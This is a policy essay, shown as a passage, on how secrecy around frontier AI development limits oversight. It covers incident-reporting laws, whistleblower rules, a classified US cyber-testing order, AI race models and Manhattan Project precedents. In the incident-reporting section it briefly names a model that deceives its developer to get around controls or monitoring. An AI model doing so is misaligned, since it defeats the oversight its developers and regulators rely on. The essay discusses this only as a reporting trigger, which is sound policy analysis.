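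The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to send the AI Office a report on the model by the time they release it. Regulators could learn from this report about months of earlier internal use, but a developer that never released the model would not have to send one.

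China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI similarly exclude organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China. Neither the EU's nor China's general AI rules therefore require developers to report every powerful model they build.

### When something goes wrong

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" even if it involves a model they have never released. California's reporting rules, as reproduced on the legal database Counsel Stack, give them 15 days from discovering the incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reporting form includes a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use. New York shortens the normal deadline to 72 hours, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes as a marked departure from California law. Illinois also set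 a 72-hour deadline.

Most of the incidents that count have already killed or injured someone, or caused catastrophic harm. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This exception is important for internal deployment, where a company's own staff may be the only people who could notice the deception.

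Governments can learn of an AI incident months after it happens, as OpenAI's Medicare disclosure shows. The incident involved access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. OpenAI discovered it in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September. Depending on the exact dates, the report came 72 to 101 days after the access and 10 to 40 days after the discovery.

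A 72-hour deadline would have shortened the second part of that delay but not the first, because all of these deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident. California's 15-day deadline might also have shortened the second part. But access to a government system, without deaths, injuries or the kind of deception described above, would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident. The state laws also require developers to report only to American officials, not to an affected foreign government.

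The European code has a wider range of reporting deadlines, from 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, through 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, to 15 days for some other serious harms. These reports go to EU authorities, so the code would not have guaranteed Australia an earlier warning either.

The public will learn about incidents mainly from anonymised totals. California's emergency office (Cal OES) must produce annual reports from January 2027, and New York's office from January 2028. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* already offers a portal where companies and members of the public can submit incident reports confidentially. These incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, as are the summaries of internal risk. The exemption may make companies more candid, but it also prevents journalists and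 researchers from checking whether the office acted on what it was told.

### Employees who speak up

Whistleblowers can expose undeclared work, so legal protection for them matters more with hidden programmes than with models on public sale. California law, as published on FindLaw, protects a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A covered employee can report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone with the right authority inside the company. Under the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107*, catastrophic risk includes risks from developing, storing and using a model, so the employee can report a danger before the model is released.

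Employees in any job are protected when they report a violation of the law, so an engineer who knew that a large company had withheld a required summary could go to the attorney general. But SB 53 would probably not protect an engineer who reported only that the company had a remarkable new model and had told nobody, if no law required the company to disclose it and the engineer could not point to a catastrophic risk. The law also does not list journalists among the people to whom an employee can safely report.

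Large companies must provide an anonymous internal channel for employees' reports, update the employee who made a report every month on the investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. An officer or director accused of wrongdoing does not receive the report about it. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that speaking up contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. This demanding standard helps employees, who rarely have access to the company's records.

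The Institute for Law & AI sees several weaknesses in these rules. They do not protect contractors or outside evaluators, whom AI companies often use to test models for dangerous abilities. The definition of a covered employee could include most of a company's security staff or only a small safety team, and the courts may have to decide. The fine for breaking the whistleblower rules is only $10,000 per violation, though an employee can also sue for damages. The attorney general also has no clear mandate to intervene if the danger breaks no law.

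Illinois copied much of California's system and also let employees report to its emergency agency. New York's act has no whistleblower section, but the Institute for Law & AI notes that the state's existing whistleblower law covers contractors and reports of public dangers that do not violate any law. A contractor in New York may therefore have better protection than one in California, where many of the leading companies are based.

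California's attorney general must also publish an anonymised annual report on covered employees' disclosures. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* excludes from the report anything that would compromise trade secrets, national security or an employee's confidentiality. If the first report, due from January 2027, records few disclosures, it will be hard to tell whether companies behaved well or employees were afraid to use the system.

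### Voluntary promises in Washington

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord in September 2026 that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. An outside auditor might learn about models unknown to the public, but the accord is not legally enforceable. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, noted that the administration had still not said how it would monitor the companies.

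A more detailed arrangement came from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told several agencies to create a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities, such as their ability to find and exploit flaws in software. The process has four parts:

1. The agencies develop the tests and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
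2. The director of the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model has reached that level, after consulting other officials.
3. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.
4. The government and the developer together choose the partners that receive early access.

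The order bars using this section to create a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. A company may ask the government to assess a model still under development, so officials could test one that never reaches the public. But asking is voluntary, and the 30-day period makes little sense for a model with no planned release.

Some observers doubt that the system is as voluntary as it looks. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it voluntary in form but stresses the institutions it creates. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. After seeing this happen to a competitor, a company may decide that it is safer to cooperate, whatever the order says about licences.

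### Why classify a safety test?

The best reason for secrecy is that publishing a detailed test of cyber capabilities could help attackers. Hickok (2026) criticises the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but accepts that classification stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. A test might also use unpatched software flaws. And if the questions became public, a developer could train its model on them, and the score would be a worse measure of what the model could do against an unfamiliar target.

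According to the Congressional Research Service, participating companies may face probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of attempts to make it misbehave. They are more likely to answer if they trust the government to protect the information. But the Service also warns that collecting so much sensitive material in federal systems would create an attractive target for hackers.

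Hickok objects that smaller companies, researchers and journalists cannot know where the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it consistently. Even some of a developer's own staff may lack the clearance to see how their model scored. She contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle testing, where the criteria and many of the records are public. The order also does not require that Congress receive unclassified summaries, and it gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

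These objections are strongest for information that would barely help an attacker. Publishing an unrepaired flaw would be reckless, but publishing the number of models tested, how many crossed the threshold and how a company could challenge a decision would carry much less risk. The threshold is a harder case because an exact description could reveal what worries the government most. Independent reviewers with security clearance could check whether officials apply it fairly.

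The Congressional Research Service warns that major developers might decline to take part, that the government might define covered models too narrowly, or that 30 days might be too short to identify the risks. Publishing the test would not solve these problems, but it would make them easier for outsiders to notice.

### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

On 3 September 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported that the advocacy group Protect Democracy had sued over the government's testing framework. The group had requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal documents but allows agencies to withhold classified information and several other kinds of material.

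The government soon released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly all of the useful content redacted. The pages showed that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, were involved in the discussions, but did not include the criteria for judging a model.

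Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, describes the framework as a way of deciding which frontier models companies can release, though the executive order gives no one that power. The released records are too heavily redacted to show whether officials use the framework this way. Protect Democracy's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that the group would continue the case and expected to agree soon on a schedule for further releases. She argues that secret criteria invite corruption and prevent outsiders from catching mistakes.

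If a court in this case eventually ordered the government to release the general criteria but let it withhold the test questions, it would separate two kinds of information that the executive order treats together. If the court accepted all the redactions, Congress would be the main body able to demand further disclosure.

### The testing centre stops publishing

A small civilian division of the Commerce Department tests AI models. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It used to publish some of its findings. Hickok wrote in June that, days after the executive order, news emerged that the administration had asked the division to stop issuing public reports on the models it assessed. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had ended.

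ABC News reported on 8 November that the White House had recently asked officials at the centre to report informally to one of its offices. The claim comes from two former government officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. There is stronger evidence for the end of publication than for the new reporting line, because anyone can see that the reports have stopped.

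Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings that embarrass a favoured company. Others think that closer contact with the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has had no permanent leader since its last director resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute now runs both.

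Both views could be right. A director with access to the president might get results faster than one whose reports nobody reads. But if the centre no longer publishes its tests, outsiders can't compare what it found with what the White House later claims. Publication wasn't guaranteed before this year either. According to the Congressional Research Service, the earlier agreements giving the government access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

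### Contracts with the Pentagon

The companies that report to California also work on classified projects for the US military. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The public could learn the companies' names and the maximum payment, but not what each model would do. The Pentagon later made agreements with eight companies to use AI on its classified networks.

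National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump signed three days after the executive order, extends this cooperation. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs security agencies to work with companies to make the most advanced frontier models widely available to national security staff. It also directs them to help companies protect data centres and advanced AI technology, which could include joint testing, research and development. The cooperation may therefore include research as well as the purchase of finished software.

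Governments have good reasons to classify much of this work. A list of the tasks that military analysts give to a model could reveal their targets, sources and weaknesses. An adversary that knew which model a command relied on could look for ways to mislead it. But a contract's existence, its total cost and whether anyone has tested the model for safety are usually less sensitive. Officials can give more detail to the congressional committees that oversee defence and intelligence.

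US state disclosure laws exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definition of catastrophic risk, so a company need not count the risks of a lawful military operation that uses its model. It may also redact its published documents for national security reasons. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

A government that trained its own model would face even fewer reporting duties. New York's definition of a developer covers individuals, companies and other non-governmental organisations, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses almost the same words. A federal laboratory that built a frontier model without a commercial partner would therefore not have to report it to either state. Its overseers would have to learn of the model through federal channels, such as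 budget requests, inspectors general and classified briefings to Congress.

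## Does secrecy make an AI race more dangerous?

A foreign government would not receive the briefings that Congress gets, so it would have to judge a rival's progress from spies, satellites and the rival's own announcements. The usual argument against secrecy is that a government in this position assumes the worst, because being overtaken seems worse than hurrying unnecessarily, and that it then cuts testing and safety work to go faster, which leads its rival to do the same.

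*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that AI is especially hard to judge because nobody can count it the way they count planes or missiles. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it would win a war.

Fear of a rival already affects policy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how companies and officials use it to argue against regulation, as when OpenAI warned Washington of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". But Abiri also notes that the measured gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. Knowing that a rival is close can cause as much fear as not knowing how close it is.

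### Three misjudged rivals

Fear of a German atomic bomb drove the early Allied effort to build one. German chemists had discovered fission, and the Allies knew little about how Germany was using the discovery. In early 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb was too distant to affect the war, and research continued on a small scale. The Allies found good evidence of this only in November 1944, when an intelligence mission read captured papers in Strasbourg. Albert Einstein, who had signed a letter urging President Roosevelt to act in 1939, told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail.

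It is less clear that fear of Germany made the work less safe. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the example of Edward Teller's worry that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicists' calculations made this look very improbable, but some remained uneasy until the first test, in July 1945. Germany had surrendered two months earlier, so fear of a German bomb can't explain the decision to go ahead. The project had also continued despite better information about Germany. Joseph Rotblat is the only physicist known to have left Los Alamos on grounds of conscience after learning that there was no German bomb to fear.

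The Americans made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union. In 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimated that the Soviet Union could have a bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest and most probably by mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. An American aircraft collected radioactive debris a few days later, but a CIA report of 20 September still repeated the old dates. Soviet secrecy had made Washington too relaxed, and it was shocked to discover the test. In January 1950 President Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would go ahead.

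The "missile gap" was another overestimate. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. By 1961, when Washington learnt of its mistake, the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues blame the American build-up on the false estimate. But the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after learning that it was ahead. Correct information did not stop the programme, which earlier orders and domestic politics may have kept going.

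These cases are famous because the errors were large. Alex Bollfrass, writing for the political science site Good Authority, compared Cold War estimates of foreign nuclear programmes with what later emerged. British and American analysts were right well over 90 per cent of the time. When intelligence agencies erred, underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. This counts against the claim that governments assume the worst when they lack information. Estimates of AI programmes may be less accurate, though, since accuracy fell as nuclear programmes became larger and more complex.

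### A model in which ignorance is safer

The strongest challenge to the usual argument comes from *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), a mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is random, with every value from 0 to a maximum, µ, equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety level, wins.

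The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium, a set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own choice. The following derivation is for two teams.

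Suppose first that neither team knows even its own capability. Both choose the same s, and each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and the added risk in those cases costs it ε/2. The gain and the cost balance when:

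se/µ = 1/2, so s = µ/2e, up to a maximum of 1.

Now suppose each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rival's. The more capable team wins in equilibrium, so a team's chance of winning is x/µ. Lowering safety by ε raises that chance by ε/[µ(1 − s′)], where s′ is the rate at which the chosen safety level rises with capability. Balancing gain and cost gives:

se = x(1 − s′), so s = x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1.

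A capable team can afford more safety because it will probably win anyway.

Finally, suppose both capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by a gap, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the other team must drop its own safety just below s − Δ. It would then get about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it accepted defeat. It accepts defeat as long as:

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, so s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, again up to 1. If the teams are nearly equal, that level is close to zero.

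If µ = 2, e = 1 and the teams' capabilities are 1.5 and 1.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 1 when neither team knows either capability, 1.5/2 = 0.75 when each team knows only its own, and 0.2/1 = 0.2 when both teams know both capabilities. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the safety level. The table also shows a less even race and the average over all possible pairs of teams.

| What the teams know | Capabilities 1.5 and 1.3 | Capabilities 1.5 and 0.3 | Average of all races |
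|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 80% | 0% | 42% |

For these values (e = 1 and µ = 2), the average risk is (1 + e)²/3µ² = 1/3 with private information and e/µ − e²/3µ² = 5/12 with public information. Public information removes the danger when one team leads by at least 1, but in three-quarters of races the lead is smaller and the leader cuts safety.

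The ranking depends on the parameters. With µ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, cutting corners matters more than skill and the teams are less hostile. The average risk is then 50 per cent with no information, 78 per cent with private information and 67 per cent with public information, so making privately known capabilities public would reduce the danger.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a race is safest when developers know neither their rivals' capability nor their own. They thought AI researchers were close to this position in 2013, when nobody knew which route would work. An established developer today knows much more about its own models than about its rivals' unreleased ones, which is closer to the private case. The more relevant comparison for policy on secrecy is therefore between 33 and 42 per cent, or between 78 and 67 per cent.

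The model also leaves out the mistake that the usual argument depends on, which is overestimating a rival. Its teams may not know a rival's capability, but they know the correct range and how likely each level is, so they never make an error like believing a rival has hundreds of missiles when it has four. The result therefore shows that accurate information can intensify competition, but it doesn't show that paranoia is harmless. The teams also can't make agreements, and Armstrong and colleagues concede in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with building the trust an agreement needs.

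### When a small lead is not decisive

In that model the team with the higher score always wins, even if its lead is tiny. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. In their version, a team's chance of winning depends on its lead in score and on a number, m, which they call decisiveness:

chance of winning = 1/(1 + exp(−m × lead)).

The higher m is, the more a lead improves a team's chance of winning. With a lead of 0.1, a team wins 52 per cent of the time if m = 1, 65 per cent if m = 6 and 88 per cent if m = 20. When m is low, cutting safety adds little to the chance of winning, so teams in a close race have little reason to do it. Public information is then safer than private information, because a team that can see it is far behind still stops taking risks. In an example with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information becomes more dangerous than private information once m exceeds about 6.

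Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness, meaning how much extra effort improves the chance of winning, to rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and extra effort had no obvious benefit. By 1942 the Americans could forecast the remaining work fairly well, and they spent heavily to finish it. This suggests openness about capabilities early in a race and more caution near the end. But nobody can measure decisiveness for frontier AI, and a government that believes exaggerated claims of rapid, certain progress may cut back on safety even if decisiveness is actually low.

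They illustrate the model with four historical cases.

| | Capabilities secret | Capabilities public |
|---|---|---|
| Small gap | South Africa's nuclear programme: lower risk | Space race: higher risk |
| Large gap | Missile gap: higher risk | Non-Proliferation Treaty: lower risk |

The space race fits the idea that seeing a rival's progress speeds up a race. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the first American satellite followed within four months. South Africa's hidden bombs are weaker evidence. No rival raced against South Africa, but it is hard to name a close competitor that would have done so had it known. States in the Non-Proliferation Treaty also have inspections and promises of civilian technology, so public information alone can't explain the calm among them.

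Another version of the model, in which the eventual loser's tests can also cause a disaster, may suit AI better because AI developers all train and test their own models. In this version, each team bears less of the harm from its own carelessness, so it chooses less safety. In the simulations, this raises the risk whether capabilities are secret or public.

### Information that lets rivals stop

Emery-Xu and colleagues leave agreements to future research, but agreements could reverse the result. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach.

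*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms racing to develop a dangerous technology. Each firm advances its technology until it decides to stop permanently. The risk of disaster depends on how advanced the leading firm's technology is, and disappears once both firms have stopped. When the technology becomes dangerous enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by that point. They don't need a treaty, because each firm knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and stop too.

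If one firm stops and its rival is slow to find out, the first firm falls behind while the rival continues and the danger remains. Racing forever can then become an equilibrium, although both firms would be better off stopping. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, this happens if finding out takes, on average, more than 15 times as long as the average time to disaster in a continuing race, and faster detection rules it out. The limit is this high because the firms in the example value survival so much.

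If firms distrust each other, a modest improvement in monitoring could do harm that a larger one would undo. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational, and that an irrational rival would never stop. With the same payoffs, two rational firms can still stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 periods to arrive. If news arrives faster, this arrangement fails, because each firm would rather keep going until it has confirmation that the other has stopped. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.56 periods.

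The models disagree partly because they consider different kinds of information. In the models by Armstrong and Emery-Xu, teams learn how capable a rival is and can use this only to decide how hard to compete. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether a rival has stopped, which gives them a reason to stop too. Knowledge of capabilities can also support a bargain. In *The IAEA Solution*, a model of technology races, the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology.

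### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a national race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. They use "superintelligence" to mean an AI system that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They accept, for the sake of argument, the two assumptions that make such a race attractive: that the first state to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this.

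If so, an American project would threaten the survival of China and Russia, since it might make their nuclear deterrents useless. They would have reason to attack its data centres or chip factories before it succeeded. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons they might not. The rivals might not understand what was at stake, but then they would not be racing the United States. The project might stay secret, which Katzke and Futerman think unlikely given the energy, supply chains and researchers it would need. Or the rivals might expect to win themselves, but then the race would be very close and leave no time for safety.

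Better security would not solve the problem. If it stopped rivals from stealing the research, which would cause the United States to lose its lead, it would also give them a stronger reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers restraint if the other shows restraint, but prefers to race if the other races. In their illustration, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one left behind gets 0. Let q be the chance that the rival holds back:

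- expected payoff from restraint: 10q;
- expected payoff from racing: 2q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + q.

Restraint is better if 10q is greater than 1 + q, so q must exceed 1/9, or about 11 per cent. If the payoff from racing alone were 8, the required confidence would rise to a third. If that payoff were above 10, each state would race whatever it believed about the other, and better information would not help. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also varies the size of the winner's advantage, from nothing to winner takes all.

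Secrecy can lower q. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. A government concerned only with national survival would go ahead. Evidence that cut the chance of China building one to 5 per cent would change its decision. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American crash programme could repeat the mistake about Germany and might provoke the race it was meant to win.

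Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival might gamble on a limited cyber or conventional attack on a data centre, even one belonging to a nuclear power, if it thought the alternative was permanent subjection. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), which draws on 43 role-playing games, offers some support for this. Players who were losing the race often used force to stop the winner deploying its AI. But the evidence is the facilitators' recollections of a game designed partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so it is a poor guide to how often real governments would attack.

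Others doubt that superintelligence would be so decisive. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. This weakens the case for a preventive attack, but also the case for racing, so it is no defence of the project that Katzke and Futerman criticise.

The claim that rivals would notice the project is more doubtful. Outsiders can probably find a very large data centre, but they can't tell by looking at it whether the models inside are a month or ten years from superintelligence. A rival could therefore attack a harmless site, or wait until it was too late to stop a dangerous one.

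### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also oppose a secret American crash programme, but they rely more on threats than on trust. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", which they compare to nuclear deterrence. A state would not bid for AI dominance because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. They think this situation largely exists already, because large AI projects are visible and fragile.

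The threat works only if rivals can find the project in time. Suppose success would be worth 10 to a government, and a sabotaged project would cost it 5. If p is the chance that rivals discover and stop the project, its expected payoff is:

10(1 − p) − 5p = 10 − 15p.

The government would go ahead unless p, the chance of detection, exceeded two-thirds. These values are invented, but a larger prize would require a higher p to deter the government, and superintelligence would supposedly be a very large prize. Detection would be less likely if the project made its main advances through better algorithms or ran on an undiscovered cluster.

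Defenders of the idea can answer that deterrence doesn't require certainty. A government planning to spend hundreds of billions of dollars might be put off by a one-in-three chance of losing it all, especially if sabotage could lead to war. Spies may also learn things that satellite images can't show. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' games, players very often stole model weights or algorithmic secrets.

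False alarms are a more serious difficulty. In the earlier example of a search for hidden data centres, about 24 of every 25 alarms were false. An inspector who finds nothing can leave, but a government that sabotages a harmless site has attacked another state by mistake. The threshold for attack is also unclear, since a commercial project and a bid for dominance may use the same chips and much of the same code. For this reason, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want rivals to have more insight into one another's projects and to state in advance how they would escalate.

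But a state that expects sabotage has a reason to hide its data centres, spread them out or put them underground, because showing them to a rival also shows the rival what to attack. The best reply from supporters of threatening sabotage is that hiding is expensive and slows a project down, so a state might accept some exposure in return for a lower risk of a mistaken strike. That is plausible for a state that wants only commercial AI. But a state that intends to dominate would lose the most by being seen, and that is the state the threat is most meant to deter.

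Sabotage might also only delay a programme, because a government can replace damaged chips and keep copies of its models elsewhere. After an attack, it would probably trust its rivals less and guard its next project more closely. Supporters of sabotage can reply that a delay is valuable if the two sides use it to negotiate, but negotiating would require some of the trust that Katzke and Futerman want both sides to build before anyone attacks.

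## Who decides when only a few people know?

Only people who know about a secret programme can decide whether to continue it, use its results or give it up in negotiations. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that can do most mental tasks at least as well as people. President Roosevelt approved the original Manhattan Project, but very few other elected politicians had any say in it. Nearly everyone else learnt of the bomb only after the United States had used one.

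### What Congress knew

Vannevar Bush, the engineer who oversaw American war research, advised Roosevelt at the end of 1942 to keep the atomic bomb from the committees that approve spending. He warned that defending the funding request there would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" (Wellerstein, 2011, *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget*). He also feared that no committee would believe the bomb was more than science fiction.

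By 1944 officials needed $800 million for the bomb. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson says only seven or eight members of Congress knew what the money was for. One senator got a phone call an hour before his briefing, telling him not to let even his staff know where he was going. Senator Elmer Thomas wrote in his memoir that he had never heard of fission until officials briefed him. Edmondson read the debates in both chambers on the military spending bill that contained the money and found nobody who questioned it.

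Other members of Congress noticed the spending anyway. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, reported in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945) that the project employed 120,000 people and that members were hearing about it from their constituents. His department had already refused to let Harry Truman's Senate committee on wasteful spending visit the Hanford site. In February 1945 Patterson told a House subcommittee that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far, then declined to answer several other questions.

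Albert Engel, a Republican congressman from Michigan, threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson recommended giving him a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel for the time being. Engel and a few colleagues toured Oak Ridge after Roosevelt's death. These members could question whether the army was overpaying for roads, but not whether or how the country should use an atomic bomb.

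### What Truman knew

Even as vice-president, Truman was not entitled to know about the atomic bomb project. His predecessor, Henry Wallace, belonged to the small group that set policy for the project in 1941, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*. Roosevelt did not tell Truman about the project, although Truman had picked up some idea of its purpose as a senator.

Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945. That evening Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told Truman only that the country was developing an explosive of enormous power. Truman's first full briefing came on 25 April, according to Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility*. Groves's memorandum for that meeting, *Atomic Fission Bombs* (1945), estimated that each bomb would equal 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT and said the weapon should help win the war sooner. Truman agreed to set up an Interim Committee to advise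 him. On 1 June the committee concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, on a target of military significance. The United States bombed Hiroshima 103 days after the briefing.

Historians disagree about how much of the decision to use the atomic bomb was Truman's. He later said it was his own, but the National Security Archive (2017), a research group that publishes declassified documents, thinks he claimed more responsibility than the record supports. He had accepted the view of Stimson, Groves and others that the military would use the bomb once it was ready. The Archive does credit him with helping to spare Kyoto, the old capital, by backing Stimson's objection to bombing it.

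Wellerstein goes further in his 2025 book. According to LifeAudio's *Truman's Deep Regret at the Atomic Age He Created*, he argues that nobody formally decided to use the bomb and that Truman probably did not know Hiroshima and Nagasaki were heavily populated cities. Publishers Weekly's review of the book, *The Most Awful Responsibility*, describes some of the evidence. Truman wrote in his journal that the target would be military personnel, and until reports of the death toll arrived, he kept saying that no civilians had died. He may have misunderstood his advisers, but he may also have been reassuring himself.

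### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

Some scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory tried to influence the decision. Seven of them, led by the physicist James Franck, finished *The Franck Report* on 11 June 1945. In it, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) described themselves as "a small group of citizens" aware of a grave danger unknown to the rest of mankind.

In June 1945, the Franck Report argued that secrecy could not protect the United States for long, because scientists elsewhere knew the basic physics. It estimated that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested a bomb about four years later, close to the first estimate. The report also argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an agreement to control nuclear weapons. It proposed demonstrating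 the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the Allied nations. The United States could then use it against Japan if those nations and the American public approved.

Arthur Compton, who ran the atomic work in Chicago, took the report to Los Alamos and gave copies to Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. The four made up the Interim Committee's scientific panel, which recommended using the bomb. Project officials were so angry about the report that they inked out some sentences in every copy.

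On 17 July 1945, the day after the first nuclear test, Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues signed *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945). They accepted that atomic attacks might be effective and that the United States might be forced to make them, but they asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the country had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender.

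Szilard gave the petition to Compton, who sent it to Groves through Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves thought such meddling endangered the project, and he had long disliked Szilard. He did not send the petition to Stimson until August. Stimson's assistant filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. Two later lists in the same archive file sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often give the date they left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate against the signers, but the lists alone don't prove that.

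### Which choices might have changed

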